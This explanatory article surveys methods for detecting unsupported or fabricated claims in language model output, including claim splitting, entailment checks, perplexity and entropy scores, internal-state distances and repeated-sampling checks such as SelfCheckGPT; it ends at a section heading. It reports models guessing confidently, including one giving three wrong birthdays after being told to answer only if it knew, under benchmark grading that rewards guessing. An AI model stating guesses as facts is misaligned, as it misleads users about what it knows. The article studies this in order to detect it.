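# Detecting Improbable and Unsupported Claims in Language Model Output: Outlier Scores, Contradiction Checks and Citation Verification

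## Improbable, unsupported, contradicted and false: four different properties of a claim

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They state falsehoods in the same fluent prose in which they state facts, and they sometimes cite articles that nobody ever wrote. Researchers call both "hallucinations", which is a loose word. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text the user supplied, and notes that the field's classifications overlap. A narrower word helps with the worst cases: a fabrication is a claim or reference that a model produced and that corresponds to nothing real. (The word implies no intent to deceive.)

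Checking everything by hand takes too long, so researchers have built two kinds of automatic checks. Statistical checks measure how much probability the model gave its own words, or whether it repeats its answer when asked again. Source checks test whether a cited work exists and whether its text backs the claim. A claim can have a low probability under the model, lack a source that backs it, or be wrong, and these are separate findings, though it is easy to infer one from another.

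### From tokens to claims

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

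p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and fifty give about 0.005. Any long text is therefore improbable, which is why perplexity, the usual score built from token probabilities, averages over tokens. The probability also depends on the exact wording. "Fell by 38%" and "dropped by 38%" state the same result and split its probability between them. The model never computes the probability that the statement is true. A token can score high because the fact is well known, or because sentences of that type usually continue that way.

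Truth and falsehood belong to claims, and a single sentence usually holds several. Take this one, in which the drug, the trial and the paper are all invented for illustration:

> In a randomized trial of 412 adults, tesprolane cut monthly migraine days by 38% (Lindqvist et al., 2019).

It contains at least five claims: the trial was randomized, it enrolled 412 adults, the drug cut migraine days by 38%, a 2019 paper by Lindqvist and others exists, and that paper reports this result. Any of them can be wrong on its own. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made splitting text into separate claims the standard first step. They had models write biographies, broke the text into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information, and computed the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported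 facts, so a single verdict per sentence would often have been partly wrong.

There is no natural limit to how finely a text can be split into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags can be cut down as far as "California exists". They ask instead that the source sentence entail each extracted claim, that the claims together cover everything checkable, and that each claim include enough context to stand alone. Their example of lost context is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and label the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct.

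Keeping the context inside a claim also has a drawback. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France, as of 2026 and without its overseas departments, has 64.5 million people. If this is checked as a single claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. The paper's method stores the core statement and its qualifiers separately and scores each part. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its factuality scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a modest improvement over a rival method that keeps the qualifiers inside the claim, which was off by about 0.09.

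### The four properties

The vocabulary for comparing a claim with a passage comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how a hypothesis relates to a premise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines three relations. A premise entails a hypothesis if one can infer the hypothesis from it, as "Two women are hugging each other" entails "Two women are showing affection". A premise contradicts a hypothesis if one can infer the hypothesis's negation from it. If one can infer neither, the relation is neutral, as with "The musicians are performing for us" and "The musicians are famous". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced 570,000 human-written, labelled sentence pairs, enough to train neural networks on the task.

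A premise usually counts as entailing a hypothesis if an ordinary reader of the premise would think the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. The distinction between contradiction and neutral can still be subtle. In an example from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), "She didn't promise to help him" contradicts "She promised to help him" but is neutral towards "She promised not to help him", because she may have promised nothing.

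A claim is improbable for a model if the model gives it low probability, or gives different answers when the question is repeated. It is unsupported by a source if the source does not entail it, and contradicted by a source if the source entails its negation. It is false if it does not match the facts. Improbability therefore depends on the model, while support and contradiction depend on the chosen source. Only falsity depends on the world itself, and no automatic check measures it directly.

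A claim that a source contradicts is also unsupported by that source, unless the source contradicts itself, but many unsupported claims are not contradicted. Min and colleagues sorted 30 claims labelled unsupported from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In seven, the problem appeared only after reading a whole page, often because the page lacked something it should have mentioned. In one, Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Three were labelling errors. For example, one man's page did not mention that he had worked for a certain newspaper, but the newspaper's page did.

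A claim can also be true without being supported by the supplied text. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark in which models describe places from a written brief, therefore records where each claim came from separately from whether it is right. A model that misreads the brief's count of restaurants makes a different kind of error from one that adds an invented number of stations. A model that adds a correct fact from memory makes no factual error, even though the brief doesn't support the claim.

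### One sentence, four situations

The invented sentence about tesprolane shows that a claim can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose first that the sentence said "raised" instead of "cut", and that the trial found this and the paper reported it. Migraine drugs seldom make migraines worse, so the model would give "raised" a low probability, and the claim would be improbable even though it is supported and true.

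If the claim says "cut" again but the paper reports no difference between drug and placebo, the claim is false and the paper contradicts it. The claim's wording is still typical of such an abstract.

Or suppose that the 2019 paper is real but describes how healthy volunteers' kidneys clear the drug and never mentions migraine. The claim is then unsupported by its citation, but it may still be true, since another trial may have found the 38% figure.

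Finally, suppose there is no such paper. The reference is then a fabrication, and again this leaves open whether the drug works.

| Situation | Token probabilities | Repeated answers | Does the work exist? | Does the work support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but surprising result | False alarm likely | Passes if the model gives the result each time | Passes | Passes |
| False but likely-sounding result | Probably misses | Catches it if the figure changes | Passes | Catches it: contradiction |
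| Real paper on something else | Probably misses | Catches it if the citation changes | Passes | Catches it: neutral |
| Nonexistent paper | May miss | Catches it if the citation changes | Catches it | Has nothing to read |

The "if" in the column on repeated answers matters because repetition exposes a fabrication only when the answers vary. If a model answers 38%, then 25%, then 44%, the variation shows that it is guessing. Semantic entropy, a measure of how far such answers differ in meaning, relies on this variation. But a model that answers 38% every time looks exactly like a model that has learned a fact. Checks that consult only the model's own answers therefore can't detect a confident fabrication, meaning one to which the model gives high probability or which it repeats whenever someone asks. Source checks can detect it in principle, provided that someone can get hold of the right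 source.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

In practice, each check becomes a detector that scores how suspect a claim is and flags every claim that scores above a threshold. A false positive is a true claim or real reference that the detector flags, and a false negative is a false claim or fabricated reference that it misses. The false-positive rate is the fraction of all true claims that are flagged, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of all false claims that are missed. Lowering the threshold catches more false claims but also produces more false positives.

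Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. If three false claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and two true claims score 0.5 and 0.2, the false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC does not measure the share of flagged claims that are false, because that share also depends on how common false claims are.

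A detector's benchmark score also depends on what the test labels mean. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels with a person's judgments of whether 900 model answers to trivia and similar questions were factually correct. A strict entailment model, which marks an answer as a hallucination unless the short reference answer entails it, mislabeled 474 of the 900, and 468 of those were answers the person had accepted. Many correct answers add a true detail that a reference answer of a few words doesn't entail.

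Language models that act as judges can also confuse unsupported claims with contradicted ones. When Valjakka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to treat missing support as an error, it made 385 mistakes, 381 of them false positives. Instructions to distinguish missing support from contradiction reduced the total to 123. Claude Opus 4.7 made 127 mistakes under the first instructions and 112 under the second, so the size of the effect depends on the judge. When the task is to summarize a document, though, treating missing support as an error may be right, because an addition from outside the document is then a fault even if it is true.

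### Why fluent falsehoods arise at all

One might blame bad training data. Kalai and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that a model can be expected to produce errors even if every training text is true. Their argument turns on a yes-or-no question: is this text valid? Any language model can serve as a classifier for that question. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this rule on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

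rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of true training text that does. The ordinary training objective pushes δ towards zero. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small for birthdays, for example, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. With both terms small, the misclassification rate is the main term left. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make valid and invalid spellings easy to tell apart. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training data lack a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones, and a calibrated model that names a date will often name a wrong one.

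After pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts of this sort should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result for a calibrated model, whose rate of hallucination is roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training data. Simulations by Miao and Kearns, cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), support the prediction. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected also fit it, since ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer.

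The bound on facts seen once does not explain fabricated citations. Home pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies repeat a publication's details, so few publications should count as seen once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, acknowledges this and suggests another cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That explanation is plausible but conjectural.

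The theorem doesn't make falsehood inevitable either, because a model could answer "I don't know", and later training is supposed to teach it when to. But when Kalai and colleagues asked one openly available model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute the persistence of such guesses to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Grading by accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, because it got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on the rest.

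The same incentive discourages developers from using the checks. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who selects for accuracy would leave the check out. When the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the version with the check scored higher, 0.52 against 0.43.

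## Improbable text: outlier scores computed from a single answer

Asking every question twice, as in the Gemini experiment, doubles the computation. Outlier scores need only a single answer because they use numbers the model already computes while writing it: the probability of each token and the internal state that produces that probability. An outlier score measures how unusual these numbers are compared with a reference, such as the model's correct answers or its training text. All such scores depend on a model's false claims being more unusual, by these measures, than its true ones. This is true often enough to make the scores better than guessing, but there are two well-documented exceptions.

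### Perplexity and token entropy

Perplexity comes from speech recognition research of the 1970s. For an answer of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁) )

The perplexity of an answer is one divided by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so an answer in which every token had probability one half has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity needs no training and no second answer, so it is the usual baseline in comparisons of detectors such as *OpenHalDet* (2026).

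Suppose a four-token statement has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0324, and the perplexity is about 2.36. If the third probability is 0.85 instead, the perplexity drops to about 1.16. Suppose the third token is the surname of the person credited with an invention. The correct surname is rare and has a probability of 0.05, while Smith is wrong but more predictable, with a probability of 0.85. A detector that flags every statement with a perplexity above 2 will flag the true statement and pass the false one.

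Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that the software picked. Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens it could have picked:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where v runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The surname with probability 0.05 could have come from two quite different situations. The model may have spread its probability evenly over twenty surnames, which gives an entropy of log 20, or about 3.0 nats. Or it may have put 0.9 on one surname and 0.05 on each of two others, which gives 0.39 nats, and the random draw happened to land on an unlikely one. The perplexity is the same in both cases. (Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, an unlucky draw can't happen.) The mean of Hₜ over an answer is its length-normalised entropy.

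Neither number records which token received the probability. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) points out that two steps can have the same ranked list of probabilities but involve different tokens. An improbable "the" is usually harmless, but an improbable dosage may not be. The paper's detector therefore combines codes for the tokens with their probabilities, which works better than using probabilities alone.

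### The Calibrated Entropy Score

An average can also hide high uncertainty in the one token that matters. If 39 tokens of a 40-token answer have an entropy of 0.2 and the surname has an entropy of 3.0, the mean is 0.27, the same as for an answer in which every token has an entropy of 0.27. The largest token entropy distinguishes the two answers, since it is 3.0 in the first and 0.27 in the second.

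Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, turn this observation into a hypothesis test. They first collect answers that a judge, either a person or another language model, has marked as correct. They pool the entropies of all the tokens in those answers and record, for every value z, the share F(z) of entropies that are no larger than z. The null hypothesis is that a new answer's entropies come from this same distribution. To test it, they look up where the new answer's mean entropy and its largest entropy fall in the reference, and combine the two results into the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES):

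CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

If the mean exceeds 70% of the reference entropies and the maximum exceeds 99% of them, the score is about 0.83. The test rejects the null hypothesis and flags the answer when the score is above a threshold. The score is not a p-value, so the threshold has to be set using trial answers with known labels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a more standard choice, compares the whole distribution of entropies with the reference, but short answers have too few tokens for it, and its median AUROC in the experiments was 0.56 at best.

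Villani and colleagues prove that both error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. They assume that wrong answers have a different entropy distribution from right ones, and that the entropies within an answer are independent. Independence holds only roughly, since neighbouring tokens had significantly correlated entropies in about a fifth of the answers. The decline can also be very slow. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a threshold that corresponds to a mean entropy half a nat above normal, the formula guarantees only that at most 69% of correct 100-token answers get flagged.

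The researchers tested ten models on eight benchmarks, with questions on trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Six were open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models, the largest of which was GPT-4.1. In 72 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, the token entropies of right and wrong answers had significantly different distributions. After the researchers shifted both sets to the same mean, the difference was significant in all 80, so the shape of the distribution carries information that the mean does not.

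This is not much information, though. In the median combination, the cumulative distributions for right and wrong answers differed by at most ten percentage points. A difference of that size is easily significant with thousands of pooled tokens, but a detector must classify one answer at a time. The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for perplexity. The tail helps on some tasks. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, CES matched or beat perplexity for all ten models, by up to 0.023. On NQ-Open, which consists of real Google queries, there was no consistent difference.

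Villani and colleagues computed each AUROC on the same answers they had used to build the reference distribution, which could inflate the results for CES. The effect is probably slight, because the reference matters little. When they replaced half of it with entropies from wrong answers, the median AUROC stayed at 0.653. F is an increasing function, so it can't change how answers rank by their mean or by their maximum, only how the two combine. The OpenAI models had a somewhat higher median than the open ones, 0.669 against 0.642, but their answers came from random sampling, while the open models used greedy decoding. The researchers note that sampling makes wrong answers easier to detect.

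### Distance from familiar text

Other outlier scores use the internal vectors from which a model computes its probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves. These scores come from out-of-distribution detection, the older task of recognising when a model is given an input unlike its training data. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has to answer "cat" or "dog" even when given a photograph of a truck. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, call an input out of distribution if its probability under the process that produced the training data is below some small threshold. Nobody can compute that probability for real photographs or texts, so detectors use a score that should rank inputs in about the same order. For classifiers, perhaps the best-known score is the probability of the top class, and most later methods also target image classifiers.

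Text generators have a similar problem with unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues, cited by Hofmann and colleagues, observed that a summarizer trained on BBC articles often wrote "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

Ren and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that a language model represents each token internally as a long vector of numbers. They average the vectors of a text into a single vector z, do the same for every training text, and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the results. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

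d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training texts vary in it. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, and the training texts have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A text 3 units to the right of the mean is at distance 1, which is typical, but a text 3 units above the mean is at distance 6.

The meaning of a large distance depends on the reference. Relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the methods compared in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), subtracts the distance to a broad general corpus, so text that is rare everywhere does not count as unusual for the task. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) fits the reference only to tokens from answers that met a standard of correctness, and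 averages the distances of individual tokens. A large distance then means the answer is unlike correct answers. This is closer to what a fact-checker needs, but someone has to label the reference answers first.

Averaging a text's vectors causes the same problem as averaging entropies. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns a set of directions from the familiar texts and computes a separate weighted average for each. Tokens that point most strongly along a direction get the most weight, so one odd token can still affect the result.

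Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summarizer trained on BBC articles, using news, forum posts and chat dialogues from four other collections as the unfamiliar material. When scores were based only on what the summarizer computed while writing, mean AUROC was 0.64 for perplexity, 0.79 for entropy, 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.96 for AP-OOD. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, perplexity was worse than chance, at 0.42, because summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to be more probable than summaries of familiar ones. In English-to-French translation the scores were closer together, at 0.72 for perplexity, 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.77 for AP-OOD. The researchers' explanation is that a source sentence leaves little choice of wording, so a spread of probability suggests a problem, whereas an article has many equally good summaries, so the probability spreads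 over them even when nothing is wrong.

An AUROC of 0.96 here means that AP-OOD can distinguish CNN articles from BBC articles, but a summary of an unfamiliar article may still be accurate. Invented answers to ordinary questions, such as someone's date of birth, matter more for detecting fabrication. Hofmann and colleagues also distinguish out-of-distribution detection, which flags unusual inputs, from many hallucination detectors, which try to identify prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully.

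### The output layer as a classifier

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to detect wrong answers. It builds on the fact that every language model contains a classifier, its output layer. At each step, this layer takes the network's last internal vector z and computes a logit, wᵥ·z + bᵥ, for every token v in the vocabulary, where wᵥ and bᵥ are the token's weight vector and bias. Greedy decoding then picks the token with the highest logit. A linear classifier chooses between cat and dog in the same way, but a language model has more than 100,000 classes.

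In this picture, one sign of a clear decision is that z points towards the weight vector w of the winning token. The weight-vector score measures this:

s = cos(w, z − μ) × ‖w‖

where μ is the mean of z over the training data. A low score means that z is poorly aligned with even the best token.

Another sign is that z lies far from the point at which a different token would win. For a rival token c, Liu and colleagues approximate the distance to that boundary by

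D(z, c) = |(w − w_c)·z + (b − b_c)| / ‖w − w_c‖

D is the gap between the two logits divided by the distance between the two weight vectors. The boundary score divides D by ‖z − μ‖ and averages the result over the k rival tokens with the highest logits. A low score means that other tokens came close to being chosen.

A two-token vocabulary shows how the boundary score differs from a probability. Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the biases are zero, and μ is the origin. If z is (3, 1), the logits are 3 and 1, the winning token has a probability of 0.88, and the boundary score is 0.45. If z is (30, 10), the boundary score is still 0.45, but the probability is practically 1. In this example, the boundary score depends only on the direction of z, while the probability also depends on its length.

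Both scores require μ, and that is a problem, because companies seldom publish their training data and the data would be too large to process anyway. Liu and colleagues replace μ with a point that they can compute from the output layer alone: the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, in the sense that their variance is smallest. They argue that in a well-trained classifier the mean of the training vectors lies near this point of greatest indecision. The solution is

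z* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀPb

where W stacks the weight vectors, b stacks the biases, P subtracts the average over the vocabulary, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. If all the biases are zero, as in the Llama model of their case study, z* is simply the origin.

The case study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the answer is a bank. The model wrote out some reasoning and then a letter. Liu and colleagues averaged each score over all the tokens and counted the answer as a hallucination if the letter was wrong. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.632, the weight-vector score 0.661, and the boundary score 0.692 with k set to 1,000. The choice of μ mattered more than the choice of k. When μ was the mean computed from CSQA's training questions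 instead of the origin, the weight-vector score's AUROC fell to 0.628, slightly below perplexity's. The boundary score's AUROC was 0.686 with a single rival and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. The three scores ranked in the same order with random sampling as with greedy decoding.

The wider tests include GSM8K (school mathematics), AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions):

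| Model and benchmark | Perplexity | Weight-vector score | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
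| Qwen-3-32B, CSQA | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-3-32B, GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-32B, AQuA | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The boundary score beats perplexity in every row. Some of the margins are small, and AQuA has only 254 questions, so a difference of two or three hundredths there could be chance. The consistency across models is better evidence than any single row. Computing the scores adds less than a millisecond to the 32 milliseconds the Llama model needs per token. On most of these reasoning tasks, the scores also did better than methods that compare several sampled answers.

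Most of these benchmarks test reasoning, though, and a wrong letter at the end of an algebra problem is a different kind of error from an invented reference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Villani and colleagues similarly report that CES loses power below about ten tokens. This is a problem for checking facts, because a wrong name, date or author usually takes up only a few tokens.

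### Rare truths and popular falsehoods

The example with the two surnames was made up, but real biographies show the same problem. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) took 157 ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had already split into facts, and traced each false fact back to the words responsible for it. If a sentence gave the right date of birth and the wrong town, they labeled only the town "hallucinated". They labeled 15% of the 18,785 words and short phrases this way. They then used 17 other models to compute the probability of every token.

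With Llama-3-8B as the scoring model, token probability and token entropy both had an AUROC of only 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false positives, 18% of the words flagged by token probability and 17% of those flagged by entropy were hallucinated. Flagging words at random would have given 15%.

Rarity is weak evidence of error. Names and numbers are hard to predict, and they are wrong more often than other words. In these biographies, 31% of proper nouns and 36% of numbers were hallucinated, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. But most of the names and numbers were right, so a detector that flags hard-to-predict words will mostly flag true ones.

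Focus, the best of the five scores in the comparison, corrects for this. It scores only keywords, and it raises a token's score when earlier tokens it depends on have high scores. It also multiplies each token's probability by a weight that is larger for rarer words, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a rare surname has a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 10, and common words with a weight of 4 share the remaining 0.95. The corrected probability of the surname is 0.5 / (0.5 + 3.8), or about 0.12. Focus had an AUROC of 0.78, but at its best threshold 62% of its flags were false positives and it missed a third of the hallucinated items. Part of the improvement may also come simply from ignoring non-keywords, because Yeh and colleagues labelled neutral words such as "he" and "on" as not hallucinated, and Focus never flags them.

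In all of these results, ChatGPT wrote the biographies but other models supplied the probabilities. A low probability may therefore mean that Llama lacked a fact that ChatGPT stated correctly. A model that scores its own text might do better.

Popular falsehoods produce the opposite error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model to say that he studied in Chicago, which the paper counts as true, although that is doubtful because he taught there and his degrees are from elsewhere. The same association can lead a model to say falsely that he was born in Chicago. For an obscure person, the model has no strong association and may produce a city that has little to do with the name.

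To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 prompts of the form "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. They classed the error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

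Existing detectors separated the unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama. For the associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, so some detectors did no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. The dividing line between the two classes of error is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below the average, but the gap between the two AUROC ranges is too wide to be explained by that.

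How often this matters depends on what people ask about. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. Among the least visited, associated errors made up 1% of Llama's answers and unassociated errors 94%. Among the most visited, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors about well-known subjects were associated errors, which detectors struggle with. An outlier score will therefore do better on a benchmark full of obscure people than in a product whose users ask about famous ones. Outlier scores still partly work on common misconceptions, since Liu and colleagues report 0.68 on TruthfulQA.

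### When the API hides the numbers

Most users reach the strongest commercial models through an application programming interface (API), a service that receives a prompt and returns text. As *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes, these services sometimes also return the logarithms of the token probabilities, but they don't return internal states. Only the provider, or someone running an open model, can therefore compute Mahalanobis distance, AP-OOD and Liu and colleagues' scores, which require those states.

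Computing entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, whereas perplexity needs only that of each chosen token. APIs that report probabilities typically list only the top few candidates. If twenty surnames are equally likely and the API lists ten, those ten contribute 1.5 nats of the true 3.0. The loss is often tolerable. Villani and colleagues used the top 20 candidates for OpenAI's models, and Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, trained a detector on the entropy contributions of about ten candidates per token, also from a single answer. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes Glimpse, a method that estimates the missing part by reconstructing fuller distributions from the partial ones an API returns.

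If the API returns no probabilities, one can feed the prompt and the finished answer to an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses a stand-in model's internal states to pick out the useful steps in the original model's reasoning, after which the original model states its confidence in its answer. With Qwen3-32B as the stand-in, detection improved on all four benchmarks and kept most of the gain from direct access. However, the two models treated as hidden in this test were in fact small open models, and one belonged to the same family as the stand-in. A commercial model with much broader knowledge than its stand-in is a harder case, because the stand-in would assign low probabilities to correct but obscure statements, as may have happened with the ChatGPT biographies.

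Without a suitable stand-in, a user has only the text to work with. They can still ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question again and compare the answers.

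## Disagreement between repeated answers: semantic entropy and self-consistency

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess because the model draws its words at random. If training has put nearly all the probability on one answer, the model will keep giving that answer, but if the probability is spread over many answers, its responses will vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example that after "Lionel Messi is a", a model should put most of its probability on "footballer", whereas after "John Smith is a", almost any profession is plausible. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and then Toronto again. All four answers are wrong, and a user who doesn't know that the capital is Ottawa could suspect this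 from the disagreement.

This kind of check needs a way to decide whether two answers agree, and most research on the method has focused on that problem.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. They judged 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented. GPT-3 then wrote twenty more passages from each prompt. The original passage came from a search for highly probable text, while the twenty new ones came from random sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. (A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and a higher one makes the output more varied.)

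The researchers tried five ways of scoring a sentence against the new passages. The one that takes the least compute counts how often each word occurs across all the passages and scores the sentence by its rarest word. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, refines this by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings. A second method measures how similar the sentence is to those in the new passages, and a third turns it into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the new passages lead to the same answers. The two best methods use entailment. One has a natural language inference model estimate how strongly each new passage contradicts the sentence. The other asks ChatGPT whether each new passage supports the sentence and averages the replies, counting yes as 0 and no as 1, so a sentence supported by 15 of the 20 passages scores 0.25.

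Manakul and colleagues reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all levels of strictness. Random flagging gets 0.73 because 73% of the sentences were false, so even weak methods look good. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.83 when averaged over a sentence and 0.88 when only the least likely token counted. The inference model reached 0.925 and ChatGPT 0.934. Token probabilities from another model, LLaMA, reached only 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the scoring method.

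Finding the entirely invented sentences in passages that were only partly invented was much harder. Random flagging gets 0.30 on that task. ChatGPT got 0.53 when it compared the sentences with the twenty passages, and 0.65 when it compared them with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead. One paragraph of reliable text thus helped more than twenty passages from the model, although it could have covered only some of the facts.

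The ChatGPT version needs about 160 comparisons for an average passage, because it checks each of eight sentences against twenty new passages. Using four new passages instead of twenty only lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.76. Another weakness is that ChatGPT is asked whether each new passage supports the sentence, so a passage that leaves out a fact counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it. A true but minor detail can therefore score badly just because the other passages cover different ground.

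### Grouping answers by meaning

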